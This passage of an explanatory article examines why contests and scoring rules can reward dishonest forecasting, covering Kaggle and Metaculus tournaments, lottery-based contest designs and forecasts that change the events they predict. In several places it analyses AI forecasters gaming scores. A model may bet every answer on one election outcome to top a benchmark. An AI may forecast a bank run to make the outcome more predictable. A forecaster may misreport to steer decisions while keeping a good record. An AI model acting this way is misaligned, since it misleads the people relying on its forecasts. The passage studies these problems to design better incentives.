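The best-documented case of playing to win is the 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, to forecast the American college basketball tournament. Each participant could submit two entries. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won, beating more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He described his method in an interview with Kaggle, which the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reprints in part. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, then used them to simulate 10,000 leaderboards. He submitted the pair of entries that finished in the top five most often.

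Landgraf estimated a 15% chance of a top-five finish with his honest forecast and 25% with the optimized pair. Some of that gain may have come from having a second entry rather than from distorting the forecasts. Both figures are also model estimates, and a single win can't confirm them.

The contest left a lot of room for luck. Frongillo and colleagues count 2,278 forecasts per entry, one for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, but a 68-team knockout tournament has only 67 games. An entrant whose team finished 79th of 341 in the 2015 contest drew the lesson "Gamble more" in a talk at useR! 2015, a conference on the R programming language. The entrant noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had manually adjusted their forecasts for a few games.

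### Staking every answer on one election

Gambles partly cancel out across unrelated questions, but not across questions that depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a language model in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. An honest model would estimate each probability under both possible winners of the presidential election and average the two. To top the benchmark, a model would instead pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

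In their worked example, a hidden fair coin stands in for the election. If it lands heads, each question has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes. If it lands tails, the chance is 1/3. An honest forecaster reports 1/2 every time, and a bold one reports 2/3 every time. Their expected log scores per question are:

| Forecaster | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1/2) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
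| Bold (2/3) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |

The bold forecaster scores worse on average but beats the honest one almost half the time. Its win rate rises from 41% over 20 questions to 48% over 100, because chance affects the result less after the coin has landed when there are more questions. If another forecaster always reports 1/3, it wins most of the remaining contests, so the honest forecaster almost never comes first.

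People have made bets like this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Paleka and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2025 did the same, because the strategy requires every answer to follow from the same assumption, and the models' answers to related questions were not very consistent. But a model could also make this bet unintentionally, by being overconfident about who would win the election.

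### Platform scores that were improper by accident

Ranking does further damage if the score itself is improper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found an improper score on Good Judgment Open, a public platform where the company Good Judgment recruited superforecasters. The platform averaged each forecaster's squared error over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days up to then.

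Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a prime minister will resign in the next two weeks, and is sure that otherwise he will stay all year. If he resigns, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If he stays, it counts for only 2/52 of the score. For a report of y during the two weeks and 0 afterward, the expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − y)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × y²

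The expected penalty is lowest at y = 0.74, so a forecaster that believes 10% can cut it from 0.081 to 0.026 by reporting 74%. The fix is to give the two weeks the same weight whether or not he resigns. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during the government-funded tournament where its method began, but that other participants had voted against correcting it.

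Ranking by average error also rewards forecasters for skipping hard questions. A forecast that states the true probability p still has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is above 0.16 when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster with an average error of 0.16 can therefore lower its expected average by skipping every question in that range, even if it knows the probabilities exactly. Its rank will then overstate its skill, although every forecast it makes can be honest.

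### Choosing the top model is also a contest

A developer that tests 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score is running a contest, even if the versions, like Aldous's simulated contestants, aren't trying to win. If some versions exaggerate and others are cautious, one that exaggerates may come first because its exaggerations happened to match events. The developer then releases a model that will keep exaggerating when its exaggerations no longer match events. Paleka and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the top model in a comparison of many is likely to look better than it is.

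Two papers from 2026 examine competition on general language model leaderboards, not forecasting ones. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A developer that submits several copies of a model gets several chances at a lucky set of votes. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

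Hays and colleagues also ran simulations based on Arena's data from January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes per pair of models, and they would disappear with unlimited votes. In the simulations, voters chose exactly as Arena's statistical method assumes, so errors in that method can't explain the gains.

Extra entries could help a builder even more in a forecasting contest, because the entries can bet in opposite directions. In the hidden-coin example with 100 questions, a bot that always reports 2/3 beats the honest forecaster 48% of the time. If the builder also enters a bot that always reports 1/3, at least one of the two beats the honest forecaster about 96% of the time.

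*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) shows that the top of Arena's rankings became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused this. Smaller differences in skill leave more of the ranking to luck, so a gamble or an extra entry is more likely to change who comes first. The same would probably be true of AI forecasters as their accuracy converges.

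### How far more questions reduce the gain

More questions clearly help when they are independent. MacKay calculated that a forecaster that is always off by 0.1 beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions but only 2% of the time over 400. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, a forecaster that knew the true distributions faced 30 rivals on five questions. It finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% when it distorted two answers. Beyond roughly ten questions, distorting a single answer gained much less. But in a larger simulation with 30 questions and 100 participants, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate ones did so about 15%.

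Finding the best forecaster in a large field can take many more questions. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if all n contestants are honest, 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² independent questions are enough, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and ε is how far the winner's accuracy may fall short of the best contestant's, measured in expected Brier reward. With 100 contestants and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,520 questions for a shortfall of 0.1 and 152,000 for a shortfall of 0.01. A shortfall of 0.01 is the difference between a perfect forecaster and one whose probabilities are always off by 0.1. These numbers cover the worst case, so fewer questions will often be enough.

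A forecaster can also respond to a longer contest by telling smaller lies. Suppose 100 contestants know that every question has a probability of 0.5, and they draw lots if they tie. If they are all honest, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one instead reports 0.49 or 0.51, choosing at random each time, while the others stay honest, it beats them all 46% of the time over 100 questions. Over 10,000 questions, its chance falls to 16%, but it could get back to 46% by reporting 0.499 or 0.501 instead. So the incentive to lie remains, but the lies that help become too small to mislead anyone much.

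Adding more questions that depend on the same event doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues propose testing models over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that any one election affects only one period. In the coin example, with very many questions in each period, a forecaster that always bets boldly beats the honest one 50% of the time over one period, 25% over two and 12.5% over three. Testing over several periods would therefore catch a model that is habitually overconfident. But a forecaster trying to win could bet boldly in one period, report honestly in the others, and still beat an honest rival half the time.

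## Contest designs that restore honest reporting

Ranking forecasters rewards exaggeration because a tiny lead in score can decide the whole prize. Most proposed remedies make each forecaster's payment or chance of winning rise linearly with a proper score.

### Paying the difference between scores

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed giving each forecaster its proper score minus the average score of the others. This difference score rewards forecasters for beating their rivals, but honesty is still the best strategy because a forecaster's own report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

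Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes 0.9, and both report honestly under the Brier reward. If the event happens, the first scores 0.96 and the second 0.99. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.19. The first forecaster's difference score is −0.03 or 0.17, so its expected difference score is 0.8 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.01. If it reports 0.95 instead, its expected difference score is −0.0125. Exaggerating by 0.15 lowers its expected score by 0.15² = 0.0225, the same amount as if it had no rival.

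The difference scores add up to zero, so the organizer needs no budget. According to *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, the forecasters in effect share a reward pool whose size is fixed in advance. In the example, the second forecaster also expects to gain 0.01, because each thinks the other is wrong. A forecaster that thought its rivals were better informed might expect to lose money and stay out, but the organizer can pay subsidies.

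The incentive to be honest disappears if only the highest difference score wins a prize. If n forecasters answer the same questions and their scores add up to T, a forecaster with score S has a difference score of

(nS − T)/(n − 1)

Since n and T are the same for everyone, ranking by difference gives the same order, and so the same winner, as ranking by S. Forecasters therefore have the same incentive to exaggerate.

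### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus uses a difference score, called the peer score, in its bot tournaments. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Yes-or-no forecasts must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps peer scores between −691 and 691. When Metaculus scores forecasts over time and a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero in the average. This avoids the distortion that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open. The bot tournaments mostly avoid the issue by scoring only the forecast in place at a set time.

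Metaculus divides the prize money according to each bot's total peer score. A bot with a negative total gets nothing, and the others receive shares proportional to the squares of their totals. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked GreeneiBot2 first with 5,442 points, Preseen-Atlas second with 5,293 and jonahSingerbot tenth with 3,750. Under this rule, first place earns about 6% more than second and 2.1 times as much as tenth. A single prize would have given GreeneiBot2 everything for a lead of less than 3%, although *FutureEval spring results* found that none of the top ten bots clearly stood apart from the rest.

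Squaring rewards some risk-taking, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. Metaculus nevertheless calls the method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions, and a calculation supports this. Suppose a bot believes the probability is 0.7 on a question where every rival reports 0.6. If it expects 500 points from the other questions, it maximizes its expected squared total by reporting about 0.72. If it expects 5,000 points, its best report is about 0.702. These figures ignore the bot's small effect on its rivals' totals. The exaggeration shrinks because each lost point reduces the square by more when the total is larger, while the extra variance from one question adds the same amount as before.

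The approximation is worse when many questions depend on one event, because a bot can make its total much more variable by betting on all of them together. Metaculus typically gives such questions less weight. A bot whose expected total is near zero also has little to lose by gambling, since a large negative total pays the same as a small one. The minimum prize of $50 has a similar effect on bots near that cutoff. And a builder who mainly wants the publicity of first place is still in a winner-take-all contest, whatever the prize formula. But the rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow only one prize-eligible bot per user, so a builder can't collect prizes on two bots that bet in opposite directions.

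### A lottery weighted by accuracy

An organizer with one indivisible prize can let scores set each forecaster's chance of winning it. Witkowski and colleagues call their version the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. On a single question with n forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (its score − the average score of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which the difference score raises or lowers. The scoring rule must give scores between 0 and 1 so that no chance is negative. The chances always add up to 1.

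With two forecasters, the first one's chance is 0.5 plus half its difference score. If it believes 0.8 and its rival reports 0.9, its chances under the Brier reward are:

| Report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 |

Under plain ranking, the same exaggeration raises its chance from 0.2 to 0.8.

Setting each forecaster's chance of winning equal to its share of the total score removes the incentive to report honestly. In the same example, the forecaster would win with probability 0.525 by reporting its true belief of 0.8, but with probability 0.529 by reporting 0.7. Total scores are lower when the less likely outcome occurs, so each point earned then adds more to the forecaster's share.

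ELF also works when a forecaster thinks its rivals know more than it does. Some earlier designs fail in this case because rivals' reports determine how much a forecaster can gain or lose. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose score is multiplied by a rival's report. If the rival always knows the outcome and reports 0 or 1, the forecaster earns something only when the event happens, so it should report 1 whatever it believes. Under ELF, rivals' reports affect only the amount subtracted from the forecaster's score. The forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because with a single prize a higher chance of winning is always better.

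Witkowski and colleagues prove that no strictly incentive-compatible contest can rank forecasters by the log score if the chances of winning vary smoothly with reports and don't depend on forecasters' identities. In such a contest, the chance of winning must itself behave like a proper score, but a chance can't fall below zero, while the log score's penalties have no limit. An organizer could restrict reports to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does, and rescale the log score to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary differences between forecasters would then have less effect on the chance of winning, and reporting honestly in the example above would win with probability 0.503.

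Making honest reporting the best strategy leaves skill with little influence on who wins. A forecaster's chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n, so with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest selects the better forecaster more often than ELF does.

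### Holding a separate lottery on each question

With many questions, an organizer can average each forecaster's chances of winning across the questions and hold one lottery. Honesty is then optimal even if the questions are related, but with n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the winner of a lottery on each question gets a point and the forecaster with the most points wins the prize. More accurate forecasters win more points on average, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. The organizer can also use the points to rank all the forecasters.

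The second version guarantees honesty only if each forecaster believes the questions are independent, so that learning about one would not change its view of the others or of its rivals' reports on them. Without independence, a forecaster may gain by misreporting, because a point is most likely to affect who wins the contest when scores are close. Suppose a bot expects to be hopelessly behind if one party wins an election and nearly level if the other wins. Points help it only if the second party wins, so it does best by answering every question as if that party had won.

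The second version also needs a lot of questions. Witkowski and colleagues' original bound grew roughly with the square of the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues improved it to

5(n − 1) ln(4(n − 1)/δ)/ε²

where δ is again the acceptable chance of failure and ε the acceptable shortfall in the winner's accuracy. This grows in proportion to n ln n, and they prove that the growth can't be slower. In large fields, (n/4) ln n questions are not enough even when one forecaster is perfect and all the others are always certain and wrong.

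A field the size of Metaculus's spring tournament, with 173 bots and 297 questions, shows why. A perfect bot facing 172 bots that are always certain and wrong would win each point with probability 2/173 and would average 3.4 points in total. Each rival would average only 1.7, but the luckiest would typically get about six. By a Poisson approximation, the perfect bot would win the prize only about 9% of the time, whereas it would win every time under plain ranking.

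### Accepting very small lies

Frongillo and colleagues found that a contest needs far fewer questions if it tolerates very small lies. They borrowed a method from machine learning called multiplicative weights, which selects a forecaster with a total Brier reward of S with probability proportional to

e^(ηS)

The organizer chooses η. If η is zero, everyone has the same chance of winning. As η grows, the method approaches plain ranking. A similar method adds random noise to every total and picks the highest.

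When η is small, a single question changes e^(ηS) by only a small percentage. Over that range the exponential curve is almost a straight line, so a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with its score on that question. Its best report is therefore close to its belief.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that if η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning some other report gives a higher chance of winning whatever the rivals do. With η = 0.0025, a forecaster would never have reason to misstate a probability by more than 0.01. This bound is more useful than a guarantee that lying gains little, which would still permit large lies for small gains. The bound also doesn't depend on forecasters reaching a particular equilibrium. However, the proof assumes that forecasters consider the questions independent and wouldn't change their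 beliefs after seeing rivals' reports. The second assumption is doubtful for AI forecasters, since a good one would often learn from another's forecast.

With η = ε/40, the method needs at most 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² questions. Allowing a 5% chance of failure and a shortfall of 0.1 in average Brier reward, the formulas give:

| Design | 100 entrants | 173 entrants | 442 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 1,630 | 1,820 |
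| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 177,000 | 196,000 |
| A lottery on each question | 444,000 | 820,000 | 2,310,000 |

The last column matches Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, which had 442 entrants and 2,278 events. That would be enough events for plain ranking if everyone were honest and the events were independent. The formula for multiplicative weights requires about 86 times as many, and the formula for the lotteries about 1,000 times as many. Even 2,278 is too high a count, since the tournament has only 67 games. All three formulas cover the worst case. With fewer than about 40 entrants, the lotteries' formula requires fewer events than the one for multiplicative weights.

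An organizer with less data can raise η, but this permits larger lies, of up to 0.1 when η is 0.025. With that setting, in the contest with 173 bots and 297 questions, the perfect bot would beat the 172 hopeless ones about 91% of the time. If its rivals' average Brier rewards were only 0.05 below its own, its chance of winning would be 0.8%, barely above the 0.6% chance if the winner were drawn at random.

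The same method can choose a forecaster for each question in turn, as a company might choose among several AI models every day. Frongillo and colleagues show that, with n forecasters and T questions, the expected total Brier reward of the selected reports is at most 2√(10T ln n) below that of the best forecaster's honest beliefs. With ten models and 10,000 questions, this bound is about 0.1 per question. They leave open whether an exactly truthful contest could need as few questions as multiplicative weights does.

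### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, tried to avoid lotteries. They blame the incentive to exaggerate on noise in outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster that said 0.06 gets a squared error of 0.88 despite its excellent forecast. WOMAC, short for Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd, instead scores each forecast by its squared distance from a reference forecast. If the reference is 0.04, the same forecaster's error is 0.0004.

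The method builds a separate reference for each forecaster on each question. It finds the weighting of the other forecasters that best predicts the outcomes of the other questions, then applies those weights to their forecasts on the current question. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a version that averages the forecasts of the most accurate few percent of the forecaster's peers. The forecaster with the lowest total distance from their references wins, with no random draw.

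They prove that honesty is an equilibrium in an idealized contest that scores forecasts against the true probability. The theorem assumes that:

- questions are independent and similar in kind;
- forecasters' errors are independent of each other once the truth is fixed;
- any belief or forecast is possible;
- errors are symmetric around the truth and follow the same pattern whatever the truth is;
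- each forecaster considers the truth more likely to be near its own forecast than far from it.

Normally distributed errors fit these conditions if forecasters start with no view about which probabilities are common, but good forecasters often have one. A forecaster that knows most questions resolve No will adjust its forecasts downward, so its errors will depend on the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that forecasters typically reason about the specific question instead of adjusting toward a general expectation.

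More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover WOMAC itself, because it requires the true probability, which no organizer knows. Suppose a forecaster has private information and believes the probability is 0.9, but expects its reference to be 0.7. Honestly reporting 0.9 then has an expected penalty 0.04 higher than reporting 0.7. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters are unlikely to end up merely predicting each other, because real outcomes determine whose forecasts count. This limits the influence of weak forecasters, but it doesn't help a forecaster that knows something the best ones don't.

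The evidence that WOMAC identifies skill is better. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and on 304 people who answered at least half of 58 questions in a US government forecasting program. They repeatedly scored people on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted squared error on ten other questions. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted that error better than ordinary squared error did. The forecasts came from contests with other rules, so the results can't show whether WOMAC would have made people more honest.

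### Why contests don't use these designs

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either ELF or Frongillo and colleagues' method, and they give reliance on randomness as an important reason. An entrant who finishes with the best score and then loses a draw will probably feel cheated. Metaculus describes its competitions as "skills-based" and judged by objective criteria, a description that would be harder to defend if a lottery chose the winners. The calculations are not an obstacle, since Witkowski and colleagues point out that an ordinary spreadsheet can run both versions of ELF.

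The objection to lotteries is partly about appearances, since luck already decides many ordinary contests. But in contests of realistic size, lotteries also add far more luck than they remove. For a contest with money to divide, Metaculus's rule seems the better compromise, because it makes large lies unprofitable for bots with high totals and pays similar amounts for similar performances.

No AI forecasting contest appears to use ELF, multiplicative weights or WOMAC. Metaculus (2026) planned 300 to 500 questions for each season of its main bot tournament and about 60 for each two-week round of MiniBench, a smaller contest with automated questions. At MiniBench's pace, collecting the 177,000 questions that multiplicative weights could need for 173 bots would take more than a century. Automation could produce many more questions, and bots can answer them much faster than people can. But the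 guarantees for both the separate lotteries and multiplicative weights require independent questions, and questions about the same few months tend to depend on the same events.

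## Forecasts that change the events they predict

A proper score makes honest reporting optimal only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, but some published forecasts, which researchers call performative, do affect it. A warning of a bank run can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a near-certain forecast that a candidate will win can lead that candidate's supporters to stay home.

The forecaster's belief p now depends on the number y it publishes, so honesty needs a slightly different definition. A report y is honest if it equals the probability the forecaster gives the event once y is public. Such a report is called self-consistent.

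### Why the best-scoring report overshoots

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.56 + 0.2y when the published forecast is y, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the probability by 2. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.70, because 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70. But it doesn't have the highest expected Brier reward:

| Report y | Resulting probability p | (y − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected reward |
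|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.7760 |
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.7900 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.7927 |
| 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.7920 |
| 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.7820 |

The expected reward is 1 minus the sum of the two middle columns. An ordinary forecaster can change only the first of these columns, but a forecaster whose report affects the event can also reduce the second by moving the event's probability away from 0.5, because proper scores are higher on average when outcomes are more predictable. The report that maximizes expected reward is about 0.767, which overstates the resulting probability by about 0.053.

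Let s be the forecast's influence, the change in p for each unit of change in y. Under the Brier reward, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

y − p = s(y − 0.5)

For other proper scores, the right-hand side is s times the slope of the honest-score curve G at y, divided by its curvature there. This closely resembles the formula for a forecaster with a small outside goal. The performative forecaster maximizes only its score, yet it behaves as if it also had an outside incentive to make the event more predictable.

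*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models both this kind of influence and the reverse, in which a confident forecast makes the event less certain. In one version of the reverse case, a forecast of y gives the event a probability of 0.7 − 0.8(y − 0.5)². The self-consistent forecast is about 0.675, but the forecaster does best by reporting 0.648, which leaves the event with a probability of 0.683. It understates because a more confident forecast would make the outcome harder to predict.

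### Honest reports are almost never optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are events for which only one forecast is self-consistent but another forecast scores higher. They also prove that if the relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the chance that an optimal report between 0 and 1 is self-consistent is zero. A tiny departure from a self-consistent report barely reduces accuracy, but it changes the event's predictability in proportion to its size. Some tiny lie therefore raises the expected score unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest-score curve is flat there, as the Brier curve is at 0.5.

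Some events have several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

p = y − 1.5(y − 0.1)(y − 0.6)(y − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Their expected Brier rewards are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. The AI can do better than any of them by forecasting 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and gives it an expected reward of 0.946. It could have honestly forecast 10%, and the bank would probably have survived.

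Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for the Brier score implies that, on a yes-or-no question, the optimal report differs from the resulting probability by at most the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. With an influence of 0.2, the error can't exceed 0.10. It reaches 0.10 when the self-consistent forecast is 0.875, because the forecaster then does best by reporting 1, which makes the event's probability 0.90.

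In their simulations, such errors also occurred outside extreme cases. With two outcomes and an influence of up to 0.5, the worst errors were as large as the bound allows. They also generated 1,000 random relationships between forecasts and events with five outcomes, and solved 948 of them. The average distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 0.100, and the middle half of cases ranged from 0.042 to 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this toy setting. The simulations don't show how common such errors would be in practice, because the relationships were random and many gave the forecast a lot of influence, whereas a bot's entry in a forecasting tournament probably has almost none.

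### A repair that works only for two outcomes

The error depends on the slope of the honest-score curve divided by its curvature, so a designer can reduce it by choosing a curve for which that ratio is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential curve G(y) = e^(Ky), for which the ratio is 1/K and the error is at most s/K, where s is the forecast's influence. If s = 0.2 and K = 20, the forecaster misstates the probability by at most 0.01.

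However, the score hardly penalizes lies in some parts of the scale. With K = 20, it penalizes a lie of a given size about 28 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. If the influence could be as high as 1, keeping the error below 0.01 would require K = 100, and the score would penalize the same lie about 17 million times as much at 2/3 as at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They warn that a model trained on such a score might forecast much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3.

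The exponential score still favors some self-consistent forecasts over others. In the bank example, it would lead the AI to report about 90%, the highest of the three. Using e^(−Ky) instead would lead it to report about 10%. To choose between the two scores, a designer would have to know in advance which forecast was better for the world.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, and the exponential curve bends sharply along that one dimension. With three outcomes, the forecast can move in two dimensions, and no convex surface bends sharply enough, relative to its slope, in every direction at once. When the forecast's influence on the event is small, the smallest error a designer can guarantee then grows at least in proportion to that influence.

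Chan's fix replaces the proper score with a fixed payment and audits, under which the expected penalty grows with the size of the forecaster's misreport. But the auditor would need some independent knowledge of the probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A forecaster overshoots if it accounts for how its report will change the event. Training can leave out that effect by treating the outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast of 0.5 for the first example, observes many outcomes, retrains the model to match them, and repeats. The event happens 66% of the time after the first forecast, so the model next reports 0.66. Its next two reports are 0.692 and 0.698, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 0.70.

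Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. These include repeated retraining, a form of gradient descent that ignores the forecast's effect on the event, and learning rules that minimize regret. Treutlein and Hudson set out this idea earlier in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Prediction markets also produce nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has only a small effect on the price.

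When several forecasts are self-consistent, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximizing the score, because retraining does not select forecasts for being easy to fulfill. But an unlucky starting forecast could still produce a bank run.

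GRPO also tends not to reward forecasts for influencing the outcome. It compares forecasts that share one outcome, so a forecast that made the outcome more predictable would raise the whole group's scores and gain little advantage. When training uses past events, forecasts cannot influence the outcome.

Neither fact guarantees that a deployed model will ignore its influence. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways a model could come to exploit it. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. A model trained only on past events might generalize differently when given evidence that its forecasts affect the outcome. And if developers or customers choose among models by their records on live questions, they will favor one that makes events more predictable, however it was trained.

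### Forecasts that guide a choice of action

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. In a simplified example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 0.5. The outbreak happens if and only if they don't impose it. A forecast above 0.5 therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 0.5 or below lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong.

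The forecaster can avoid this by giving two probabilities, 1 for an outbreak without distancing and 0 for an outbreak with it. Both are correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things affect which, a correct conditional forecast is sure to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. If that action is described too vaguely, the forecast can still affect the outcome in other ways. Hudson's example is a professor who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy one of them could lead him to order something cheap there, which could make the forecast come true.

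Conditional forecasts create a different incentive to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen action gets a score. In Othman and Sandholm's standard example from 2010, a decision maker must choose between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and wants the one more likely to succeed. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected Brier reward is 0.75. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the forecaster's expected reward rises to 0.8125 because that action's failure is fairly predictable.

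Nobody observes what the first action would have done, so no outcome will expose the lie. The forecast for the second action is honest, so the forecaster will build up an excellent record while giving bad advice. Unlike Boutilier's weather forecaster, who gets a kickback from the banquet hall, this forecaster has no stake in the decision beyond its score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster fixes this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

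### Choosing at random

One way around the theorem is for the decision maker to take every action with some probability. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The forecaster's expected reward from an honest report is

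0.9 × (0.75 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.8125 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5625

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is more likely. If it understates the first action's chance of success as 20%, it loses 0.3² = 0.09, as it would on an ordinary question.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has a positive chance of being taken. The decision maker in the example has to take the worse action one time in ten, and some actions are too bad to risk at all. Scores for rarer actions are also multiplied by larger numbers. The score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, and the possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Paying an AI system might cost no money, but Hudson points out that training on very rare actions needs a very large amount of data.

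### Paying the forecaster in shares

Another solution is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and then follows the recommendation. If the firm gives the expert shares in the project, the expert does best by recommending the action that is best for the firm. To learn how good the action is, the firm can sell shares at a range of prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the firm offers shares with a total potential payout of $1, spread evenly over prices from $0 to $1. An expert who believes the recommended action has a 50% chance of success buys every share priced below $0.50 and expects a profit of $0.125. Recommending an action with a 25% chance of success would reduce the expected profit to $0.031.

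In general, the expected profit is p²/2. Doubling the payments gives Damani and colleagues' training reward, x − (y − x)². Their model chooses the answer it reports its confidence in, just as the expert chooses the action.

This method elicits less information when the project has more than two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action, not about the probability of each outcome. A reward for getting those probabilities right would favor predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to end badly. Under the version of the Brier score they use, an honest forecaster scores 0.25 for recommending the first action and 1 for recommending the second.

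The firm also must state in advance how much every outcome is worth to it. This may be easy for a company whose only aim is profit, but Hudson regards it as a well-known difficulty in aligning AI. An AI system rewarded this way might also gain by changing what the decision maker values or reports.

Boeken and colleagues recover the probabilities for the chosen action by adding a small proper score to the payment. If success is worth 1, the decision maker could pay 1 for success plus 0.2 times the Brier reward. In the two-action example, an honest forecaster has an expected payment of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one who steers the decision maker toward the second action can expect only 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than the gap in value between any two actions, so the decision maker has to know how small that gap could be. If it could be tiny, the bonus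 must be tiny too.

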